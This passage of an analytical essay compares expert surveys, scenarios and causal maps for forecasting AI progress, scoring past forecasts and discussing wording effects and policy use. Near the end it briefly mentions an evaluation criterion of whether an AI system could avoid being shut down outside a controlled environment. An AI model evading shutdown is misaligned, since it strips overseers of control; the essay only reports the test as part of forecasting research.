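The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath forecast may be less impressive than the starting score of 2% suggests. OpenAI's o3 model raised that score to 24% around the time of the survey, so some participants may have known that most of the increase had already happened.

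They did worse on AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected far more public concern than there was. The revenue figure in the survey was several months old, but Epoch AI estimates that with an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion, the growth rates many participants had in mind would still have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion. One participant, writing for Planned Obsolescence, scored her own forecasts and found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

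The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the pool's skill, but these results give no reason to assume that a pool that forecasts benchmarks well will also forecast risk ratings well.

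As in the XPT, participants with different long-term views made about equally accurate short-term forecasts. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone who doubts that the benchmarks measure what matters can expect high scores next year and still put HLMI decades away.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says he underestimated it too. Todd thinks readers should have taken a chief executive's "in six months" to mean "in six to eighteen months". He isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued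 in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But his ranking of superforecasters and experts matches the results on the XPT's AI questions.

### Did the canaries come first?

Cremer and Whittlestone published their map in February 2021, so it can be checked against more than five years of progress. The advances that the canaries were supposed to unlock are the easier part to check. They define mathematical reasoning as the ability to find proofs and follow logical deductions, and AI's results at the 2025 Olympiad are strong evidence of this ability. They define reading comprehension as detecting narratives, themes and relations between characters in long texts, and QuALITY is a reasonable test of at least part of that.

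The canaries are harder to check. On the map, mathematical reasoning depends on representations that allow variable binding, so AI systems should have acquired those representations first. A system that writes "let *n* be an odd number" and then uses *n* correctly for the rest of a proof has attached a symbol to something and reused it. If that counts as variable binding, any system that can write proofs has it by definition. The dependency on the map would then be correct, but the canary might give no warning because it could first appear in the same model as the advance.

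However, Cremer and Whittlestone's canary requires more than correct behaviour. It includes the ability to form representations that are abstract, discrete and "disentangled", meaning that different parts of the input stay separate. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside AI models, could look for these. If they found that a medal-winning system represents *n* but mixes it with everything else, the advance would have happened without the canary, so the arrow would be wrong. The same medal could therefore count for the map if the canary is defined by behaviour alone, but against it if the canary also requires disentangled representations.

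Flexible memory has a similar problem. Two of its arrows lead to continual learning and to acting in environments where rewards come long after actions, and AI hasn't advanced equally on the two. Hobbs and colleagues, with evidence up to October 2025, list continual learning among the areas where AI still lags behind people. But by May 2026, the best model in METR's tests could usually complete software tasks that take a person three hours, and an early mistake on such tasks may not show until much later.

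A system that writes notes to a file and searches them the next day may or may not have flexible memory. If it does, the canary has arrived, but continual learning is still weak. If it doesn't, AI has become much better at long tasks without the canary. The second case would refute an arrow that meant one capability was impossible without another, but neither case refutes the looser meaning that the map allows.

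The third canary, positing unobservables, has two definitions in the same paper. The main text defines it as the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. The appendix defines it as the ability to account for unobservable phenomena, "particularly in representing and navigating environments". A chatbot that can explain why a character in a story lied might satisfy the first definition. To satisfy the second, a delivery robot might have to slow down near a parked van in case a child is behind it.

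Cremer and Whittlestone set no test or pass mark for any of the three canaries. They suggested that people on prediction platforms could forecast progress towards canaries, which would have required someone to write a test. One test for flexible memory might require a system to work in a new job for a month and then correctly answer 90% of questions about its first week. The result would depend partly on the choice of job and questions, but people who disagreed about the map could still agree on whether a system had passed.

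Even then, a single canary would be weak evidence about the whole method. The map has arrows from flexible memory to five other abilities. If all six arrived in random order, flexible memory would still come first one time in six. No group of experts drew this map, so if it failed, that wouldn't show that a map drawn by such a group would fail too.

### The OECD's plateau

When the OECD published its scenarios in February 2026, AI had already exceeded the Progress Stalls scenario on software tasks. Even half of the Government Office for Science's 12-hour figure would exceed the 4 hours that the scenario allows for 2030.

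The verbal description has held up better. Hobbs and colleagues write that in this scenario AI can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but makes things up and isn't reliable. It usually needs people to write detailed prompts, supply context and check the results. "Hours" covers both three-hour and twelve-hour tasks, so a reader with only this description could look at METR's 2026 results and conclude that AI had stalled as in the scenario.

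The software results are also irrelevant to most of the scenario's nine ratings. Robots might still be at level 2 in 2030, as they are in Progress Stalls and Progress Slows. To score the whole scenario, someone would have to rate the systems of 2030 on all nine scales, preferably without knowing which scenario each rating would support.

The four scenarios are almost impossible to refute as a set, because any result between Progress Stalls and Progress Accelerates will resemble one of them or a mixture of two. Hobbs and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions, so this is not a failure to do what they set out to do. But if progress in 2030 looks like Progress Continues, the OECD will deserve little credit for foreseeing it, because it treated the other three as plausible too. The experts' expectation that AI would follow Progress Slows or Progress Continues is more informative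 and closer to a pooled forecast.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is much easier to score because it contains dates and numbers. The scenario describes AI progress from 2025 to 2027 in detail, with AI systems going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. A small team at the AI Futures Project wrote it, not a panel of experts, so its record doesn't show how well experts predict when they build a scenario together.

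Two members of the AI 2027 team, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026, they estimated that overall progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so 12 months of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months. In July, they added that newer data pointed to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

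The scenario's error ranges from 16% to 42%, depending on how the measures are combined. Averages over categories of predictions put progress at 0.58 to 0.66 times the predicted pace. If every prediction counts separately, the mean is 0.75 and the median 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo think counting by category is better, which also makes the scenario look less accurate.

At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75, they would run from roughly August 2027 to December 2028, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect later dates, before any speed-up from AI doing AI research, because they think computing power for training and the number of researchers will grow more slowly. The grade so far covers only the early part of the scenario, so fairly accurate predictions for 2025 don't show that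 the move to superintelligence will follow at the same reduced pace, or happen at all.

Naam, an outside critic, gives a much harsher assessment in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either predicts. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't published the same kind of detail.

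Naam's argument also limits what the underestimates in the XPT and LEAP can show. Experts may have underestimated progress on test scores without underestimating AI's ability to do a researcher's job. The AI Digest survey is a partial counterexample, since its participants were much further off on revenue than on most benchmarks, and revenue is some evidence that customers find AI useful. But people can pay for an assistant that saves them an hour a day long before it can do the whole job.

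### No direct trial yet

The AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* offer the closest comparison between a pooled forecast and a framework, because both covered 2025. The survey's median was close on most benchmarks, while the scenario predicted faster progress overall than occurred, even though it drew on a few more months of evidence. This slightly favours pooling, but they predicted different things, and neither came from a panel of experts. Many survey participants shared the scenario's general expectation of rapid progress, so the comparison can't show how a sceptical group would have done with either method.

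None of these studies tested both approaches on the same AI questions, with one group pooling separate answers and another building a framework first. Sarma and colleagues complain about the lack of resolved forecasts, which is a serious obstacle for AGI but much less of one for smaller questions. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had resolved by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

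A trial could therefore start with near-term milestones. Researchers could write a test for each of 20 milestones and recruit 50 experts. A randomly chosen half would give dates separately, and the other half would agree on a map before giving theirs. The researchers could then score both groups on the dates and on the order of the milestones, since a map's arrows mainly show order. Twenty milestones make 190 pairs, but these would provide far less evidence than 190 independent questions, because a single late milestone could put 19 pairs in the wrong order.

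## Whether the same experts would give the same answer twice

Researchers don't have to wait for HLMI to find out whether experts' dates for it depend on the wording of the question.

The AI Impacts surveys pass the easier test of asking a similar group the same question in another year. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of dramatically faster technological progress two years after HLMI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For thirty years after HLMI, it was 80% in all three surveys, even though ChatGPT launched between the last two.

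### Asking for a year or for a probability

In these surveys, a random half of the participants answer with years and the other half with probabilities. The two halves should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the form of the question. The table shows median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski lists them.

| | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
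|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% after 20 years | 30% after 20 years, 50% after 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 10% after 40 years, 50% after 70 years | 2% after 20 years, 10% after 50 years |

The pooled curves for HLMI show the same pattern. The curve from people who named years reaches 50% after 17 years, and the curve from people who named probabilities reaches it after 34. The gap is a little more than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues give as typical for such shifts.

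Part of the reason may be that only one form lets people express doubt that the event will ever happen, by entering 0% for every year. On the other form, they have to give the year when their probability will reach 90%, and doubters may settle for a round number they don't really believe. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the whole difference. Each participant saw only one form, so we can't tell from the surveys how much any one person's answer would have changed on the other.

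Wording can have a far larger effect than this. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. Others saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. Katja Grace doubts that her participants are this confused. She points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who means one in a million would probably type 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

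### Tasks or occupations

Changing "every task" to "every occupation" moves the date much further. The 2023 pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still had no clear explanation for the gap when it published the latest results.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the researchers really expect to build AI that does everything better than people and then leave it idle for generations. He adds that AI would already be doing the AI research during two of those generations. Probably very few participants believe this. Most answered only one of the two questions, so they never had to reconcile the dates.

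Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI question told participants to assume that science continues without major disruption. But to account for the 69-year gap, participants who weren't told this would have had to expect disruptions lasting decades. Participants may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work than tasks do. If so, we would expect them to name manual jobs when asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, but the most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and the sciences, with 77.

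The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before participants gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of one of the last jobs likely to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine performing surgery has the obstacles fresh in mind. AI Impacts could easily test this by asking some participants about all occupations first.

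### What averaging over the wordings does

AI Impacts gets its 2047 forecast by averaging over the two forms of the HLMI question. It replies to critics that using several wordings is safer than using one, and that it reports the differences openly. Grace lists inconsistency between wordings first among the survey's serious weaknesses.

Averaging the answers to two wordings is more accurate than using either alone if one wording produces dates that are too early and the other produces dates that are too late by a similar amount. But both could be too late, and then the average would be too. The average also depends on which wordings the organisers thought of. Adamczewski's combined curve reaches 50% in 2073 instead of 2047, mostly because it adds the question about occupations. A reader who sees only one of these dates can't tell that the experts would have given another if AI Impacts had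 asked differently.

Adamczewski still defends averaging. He argues that scientists constantly combine measurements that differ in some respects, and that anyone who objects to combining tasks with occupations should also object to combining years with probabilities. He accepts that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable". He also found that reporting the results separately doesn't ensure that readers see both. Of the first 20 articles he found that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the two targets. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and one gave both.

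These problems cast less doubt on the change in forecasts over time than on the dates themselves. Even the later of the two HLMI curves, at 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported these figures as probabilities, such as a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

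Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote, for example, may well be close to certain to win.

Dan and Eva, the two hypothetical AI researchers, give the same answer but hold very different beliefs. Dan thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The share he expects on average is therefore 23%, which is his answer. Eva is certain that progress will be moderate, but she expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, so she also answers 23%.

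The best answer even depends on how LEAP scores it. Suppose a third panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share is then

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

This is her best answer if the penalty is the square of the error. If the penalty is the size of the error, her best answer is 10%. Her actual probability for rapid progress is 20% in both cases.

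The pseudonymous writer titotal says in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that LEAP scores this question by squared error, but doubts that many panellists did such calculations in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, and a superforecaster who had answered it admitted he had misread it. By early December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. The text now matches the question, but the correction can't show which question the panellists had in mind when they answered.

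The institute asked for predictions of the panel's vote because people may disagree in 2030 about which description came true, which would make a direct probability impossible to score, whereas votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also pointed out that the report's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, which is fair, since the dispute concerned one question out of 18. But titotal's remedy would still produce a countable result. Panellists would first give their own probability for each scenario, then predict the panel's verdict in a separate question.

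### Would a second panel draw the same map?

Nobody seems to have asked two separate panels to map the same AI milestones, so the reliability of such maps is mostly unknown. The closest evidence comes from other fields where people draw similar diagrams.

Engineers use *fault trees* to show how failures of single parts can combine to disable a whole system. In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had teams from several countries analyse the same emergency water supply at a French nuclear power station. Amendola (1986) describes the results in *Uncertainties in Systems Reliability Modelling*. The teams drew different trees, and their estimates of how often the supply would fail differed by more than a factor of ten. Their estimates moved closer together once they all worked from one tree. These teams were analysing a system that engineers had designed and fully documented.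 Experts who map the way to HLMI have no such plans, so they would probably agree less.

Causal maps are also subject to framing effects. In *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004) had some participants draw a causal map freehand and others judge every possible pair of factors in turn. Judging pairs produced more elaborate maps, but participants found that method harder and thought its results represented their views less well. Cremer and Whittlestone's experts might likewise draw more arrows if they went through every pair of milestones than if they started with a blank sheet. That could change which milestones become canaries, because the choice depends partly on the number of arrows.

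A test with two panels would need a careful measure of agreement. With 34 milestones, there are 34 × 33 = 1,122 possible arrows. Suppose two panels draw 60 arrows each and 20 of these are the same. The panels then agree about 93% of the possible arrows, since both leave most of them out. But of the 100 arrows that at least one panel drew, they share only 20. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

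*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*,

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement one would expect if each panel had placed its arrows at random. Here *pₒ* is 0.929 and *pₑ* is 0.899, so *κ* is about 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical maps. An official who heard "93% agreement" would trust the map far too much.

Readers can also disagree about how advanced a scenario is after its text is final. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to AGI and far too ambitious for the slowest option. A LEAP researcher replied that others had said the slow scenario had already come true.

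### "Likely", "unlikely" and "plausible"

People who avoid numbers still have to describe probabilities in words, and readers interpret those words very differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, recalled an official estimate from 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

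An official scale for probability words doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to interpret sentences from the panel's reports. Many took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even with the panel's definitions at hand. Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the sentence itself gave the range in numbers.

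Scales also define the same word differently. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, "unlikely" meant 10% to 40%. For the IPCC it means at most 33%, and for British intelligence analysts roughly 25% to 35%. A 38% chance is therefore "unlikely" on the survey's scale but not on the other two.

"Plausible" is even vaguer, and scenario writers depend on it more. Ben might call a future plausible because nothing rules it out, even if he gives it a 2% chance, while Clara might require 20%. When the Government Office for Science removed combinations of outcomes that didn't make sense together, its experts had to decide what was plausible without a numerical threshold. A panel of people like Ben would have kept more of the 32 combinations than a panel of people like Clara, and the two panels might then have voted for different scenarios.

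### Why a detailed story seems more probable

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone: *P(A and B) ≤ P(B)*. People often judge otherwise, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe a test on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

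The AI Impacts data show something similar. In 2023, one group of participants gave the probability that advances in AI will lead to human extinction or an equally permanent loss of power. A second group gave the probability that this will happen because people can't control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Yet the second group gave higher answers, with a mean of 19.4% compared with 16.2% and a median of 10% compared with 5%. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The 2022 survey shows a gap in the same direction.

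Scenario writers add causes and details because readers can't picture or plan for a bare statistic. In the *Transformation Economy* narrative, for example, capable AI leads to mass automation, which leads to high unemployment. Each added detail makes the story more coherent but less likely to happen in full.

Considering several detailed stories can distort judgement even if each is reasonable. Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political Judgment*, had experts on Canada and Japan work through possible futures for those countries and judge how probable each was. Their probabilities added up to well over 1, although only one of the futures could happen. The exercise most affected the experts he calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and see several sides of a question. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research. Open-minded people apparently find it easier to believe each story while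 thinking about it.

Clara originally gave a 15% chance that AI will do most remote office work by 2040. Suppose the researcher then asks her to imagine three ways this could happen, and she gives them 15%, 15% and 10%. She also imagines two ways it could fail to happen and gives them 40% and 50%, which brings the total to 130%. The researcher could divide everything by 1.3 to bring the total back to 100%, but Clara's chance that it happens would then be 31%, twice her original answer. That figure would probably have been lower if she had imagined two ways it could happen and three ways it could fail. The scaled numbers look consistent, but they are still influenced by whoever chose the scenarios.

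### Resolution criteria and tests

For numerical forecasts, the usual remedy is to write *resolution criteria*, which state in advance exactly what counts as the event and who decides whether it has happened. These would probably narrow the gap between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations. For instance, AI Impacts could list fifty occupations and specify a test that a machine must pass in each.

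Shared definitions wouldn't remove the gap between answers given as years and answers given as probabilities, because both halves of the sample already read the same definition of HLMI. To reduce it, the organisers have to show people where their own answers conflict. If Ben says that HLMI has a 50% chance within 20 years, and an hour later gives it 30% for the same period, the researcher can show him both answers and ask which he wants to keep. The facilitator in a SHELF exercise does much the same when she reads out what the group's curve implies. AI Impacts gives each participant only one form of the question to avoid confusion, which is sensible with thousands of busy respondents, but a standing panel such as LEAP could ask its members both ways.

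Exact criteria also make questions longer. LEAP's scenarios took up several pages because the researchers wanted to define slow and rapid progress precisely, and after reading them some panellists lost track of what they were supposed to predict. Short questions about single events avoid this problem, although each covers only a small part of a scenario.

The canaries lack the tests and pass marks that milestones on a map need. For example, "notices its own mistakes" could become "finds 90 of 100 errors that testers have hidden in its work". Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers for rethinking long timelines. One trigger, that AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, is nearly a test already. Another is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Two observers of the same laboratory could disagree about whether this had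 happened, because the trigger doesn't define how to count research or what "substantially" means.

With such tests, two panels would at least draw arrows between the same things. The organisers would still have to choose between the strict and looser meanings of an arrow before the experts start drawing, or the two maps couldn't be compared.

Checking whether any of this works takes much less effort for a survey than for a map. AI Impacts can randomly assign respondents to one of two wordings within a single survey. For a map, the organisers need a second panel of experts who haven't seen the first panel's work, and another round of interviews and discussions.

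## What each approach gives a decision-maker

Suppose a city is about to rent offices for its clerical staff. For $1 million, it can add a clause that lets it end the lease early. The clause would save $20 million in rent if AI does most remote office work by 2030, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth buying if the probability of AI doing that work by then is above 1/20, or 5%.

One panel of experts puts the probability at 3%. At that probability, the expected saving is $600,000 and the city should refuse the clause. Another panel puts it at 9%, which raises the expected saving to $1.8 million, enough that the city should buy the clause. A set of scenarios that includes this future as "plausible" doesn't help the city decide, because Ben uses that word for a 2% chance and Clara only for 20% or more.

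If the city trusts both panels equally, it can average their forecasts to 6% and buy the clause, for an expected gain of $200,000. It can also work out how much to spend on finding out which panel is right. If it knew, it would buy the clause only if the correct forecast were 9%. It would then have an even chance of an expected gain of $800,000 or no gain, which averages $400,000. Finding out is therefore worth up to $200,000.

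### Forecasts that depend on the policy

The clause doesn't affect what AI will be able to do. Governments adopt many other policies to change what happens, and for those a plain forecast isn't enough. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 million, and without it there is a 9% chance of an accident that would cost $20 million. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance to 2%, which saves $1.4 million on average, but not if it lowers the chance only to 6%, which saves $600,000.

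Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, in which experts say how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They think officials have made little use of forecasting partly because it has lacked forecasts of this kind.

Conditional forecasts can mislead, though, if governments tend to act when things already look bad. Suppose Eva thinks AI is equally likely to look dangerous or harmless in 2028. If it looks dangerous, she gives an accident a 20% chance without the rule and 10% with it. If it looks harmless, she gives 2% without the rule and 1% with it. She also expects the government to pass the rule 90% of the time if AI looks dangerous and 10% of the time if it looks harmless. Her probability of an accident is then

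- 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 9% if the government passes the rule;
- 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% ≈ 4% if it doesn't.

An official who saw only these two figures would conclude that the rule more than doubles the risk, although Eva thinks the rule halves it. The organisers can prevent this mistake by asking her to imagine that the government tosses a coin to decide whether to adopt the rule.

### Choosing a capability to monitor

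Suppose a regulator can test AI systems for only one capability each year. She could choose noticing mistakes, remembering earlier jobs or learning each firm's procedures. Anna, Ben and Clara's pooled curve reaches 50% in 2040, but this doesn't help her choose. If that date moved to 2035, she would know that she had less time, but she still wouldn't know which capability to test.

Their map helps her choose what to test for. She can test for noticing mistakes if she wants an early warning, or for learning procedures if a later one would do. But the map doesn't show how many months of warning either test would give her, so she can't use it alone to decide whether the tests are worth their cost.

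The regulator could also compare the capabilities by their value of information, meaning how much learning about each one would change a forecast. The pool gives a 36% chance that AI will do most remote office work by 2035. Suppose a forecaster who agrees with that figure thinks there is a 40% chance that systems will notice their own mistakes by 2028. She would raise her estimate to 48% if they do and lower it to 28% if they don't. Learning the answer would therefore change her estimate by an average of 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.6 points. If learning whether systems will remember earlier jobs would change it by only 4 points, the regulator should test for noticing mistakes. But someone has to identify the capabilities before anyone can make these forecasts, and a panel has to do that before it can draw a map.

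### RAND's advice on scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date. Planners should choose futures that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, especially ones nobody has prepared for. They should also avoid planning mainly for comfortable futures.

This advice partly reflects low confidence in the predicted dates. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions as low in robustness. They rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts, as high. The rating for the shift seems too high. They say that several independent methods show it, but also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

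Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting of the RAND report from the lead researcher's outlines, and the research team corrected invented citations, factual mistakes and overconfident claims. The recommendations rest on arguments and published work, not on new data, so readers can judge most of them without having to trust whoever drafted them.

Besides scenarios and observable triggers, Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each policy to the evidence that matters for it. Security agencies should respond when a dangerous capability first exists, even if nobody is selling it yet. Workforce policy can respond to job losses and changes in wages, while support for research should continue whatever the timeline. They add, however, that retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government that waits for mass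 unemployment before starting them will be too late.

They also warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. Because officials can't easily say in advance which result will matter or what the right response will be, a trigger should start a review.

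That is sensible, but it lets officials hold a review and then carry on as before. A stricter trigger would also specify who has to hold the review, how soon, and which decision they must confirm or change in writing. For example, if an AI system completes a three-week software project by itself, the city's finance committee could have sixty days to reconsider its lease.

### Setting priorities without probabilities

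A government can't prepare fully for every plausible scenario, and a list of scenarios without probabilities doesn't show where to spend first. Suppose a centre for testing AI systems and a retraining scheme cost the same, and an official can afford only one. The table shows the benefit of each in three scenarios, in millions of dollars.

| | Progress stalls | Steady progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
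| Testing centre | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Retraining scheme | 1 | 9 | 3 |

If the scenarios are equally likely, the testing centre is better, with an average benefit of $5 million against $4.3 million. If steady progress has an 80% chance and the others 10% each, the retraining scheme is better, with $7.6 million against $5 million. An official who says she has no view on the probabilities still has to choose, and whichever she picks will be the better option only under some probabilities.

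Sarma and colleagues would start with investments that are useful in every scenario, such as technical staff and the ability to evaluate AI systems. If one option is the best in every scenario, the official doesn't need probabilities. But an option that is useful in every scenario may not be the best in each. For example, the testing centre helps in every column of the table, but it is the wrong choice if steady progress is likely enough.

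Another common argument is that preparing too little for early AGI would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues accept that this argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any precaution. If a $1 measure would prevent a $1,000 loss, it breaks even when the loss has a 0.1% probability. If the loss is $1 million, a probability of one in a million is enough. Precautions also have drawbacks that are hard to see, such as rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, or research that never gets done as a result.

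Even so, they advise security agencies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because an agency would lose far more if a dangerous capability surprised it than if it built a testing centre too early. This may well be right, but it depends on how likely the short timelines are. The case is strong if they have a 10% chance, but probably not if they have a one-in-a-million chance. Rough weights, such as "at least twice as likely", would often be enough to set priorities and would let other people challenge the official's reasoning.

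### Four months of argument in the XPT

When two panels give the city 3% and 9%, having them talk to each other may not bring their forecasts closer. The XPT gave experts and superforecasters four months to talk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. The median expert still gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

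Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to score their forecasts for a long time. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The first finding has another explanation, though, because someone can reasonably share other people's expectations about AI development until 2030 and still think that AI will become dangerous later.

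Participants who commented on the announcement blamed more practical problems. One had never had a productive discussion of this kind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. Another, whose teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. If they are right, the XPT's results reflect poorly organised discussion more than the limits of discussion itself.

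### The search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and video calls. It ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptical about AI risk. The other eleven were domain experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

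The participants forecast the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would most change their forecasts. Most had to resolve by 2030. The researchers scored each candidate by its value of information (how much a participant expected the answer to change her forecast) and by how much it would narrow the gap between a sceptic's forecast and a concerned participant's.

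During the project, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started giving AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments doesn't seem to explain the gap.

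The best question for bringing the two sides together was what ARC Evals (now METR) would find when it tested whether AI systems can act on their own. One criterion was whether a system could avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. A typical sceptic and concerned participant began 22.7 percentage points apart. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, to 21.48 points.

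The researchers found it hard to say whether 5% is a little or a lot, because nobody had used these measures on AI questions before. Dan and Eva's disagreement about AGI by 2035 (58% against 22%) gives some idea of the scale. They differed only about whether current methods suffice. Suppose a system that learns a job from experience has a 40% chance of appearing by 2028 if current methods suffice and a 10% chance if they don't. Dan's forecast for such a system is then 34% and Eva's is 16%, so the researcher uses the average, 25%.

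If the system appears, the gap between Dan and Eva falls from 36 points to about 26. If it doesn't, they move to 54% and 19%, which are 35 points apart. The expected gap is 0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 35, or about 33 points, so on average the question closes only about 9% of the original gap. Dan and Eva fully agree on what the evidence would mean, which real opponents seldom do. Compared with that 9%, closing 5% with a single question isn't a bad result, but it leaves nearly all of the disagreement in place.

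### What the two sides disagreed about

The participants were forecasting AI risk, and timelines were only one reason for the gap between the two groups. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in all relevant areas, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Short-term questions might therefore explain more of a disagreement that was only about dates, but this project can't show whether they would.

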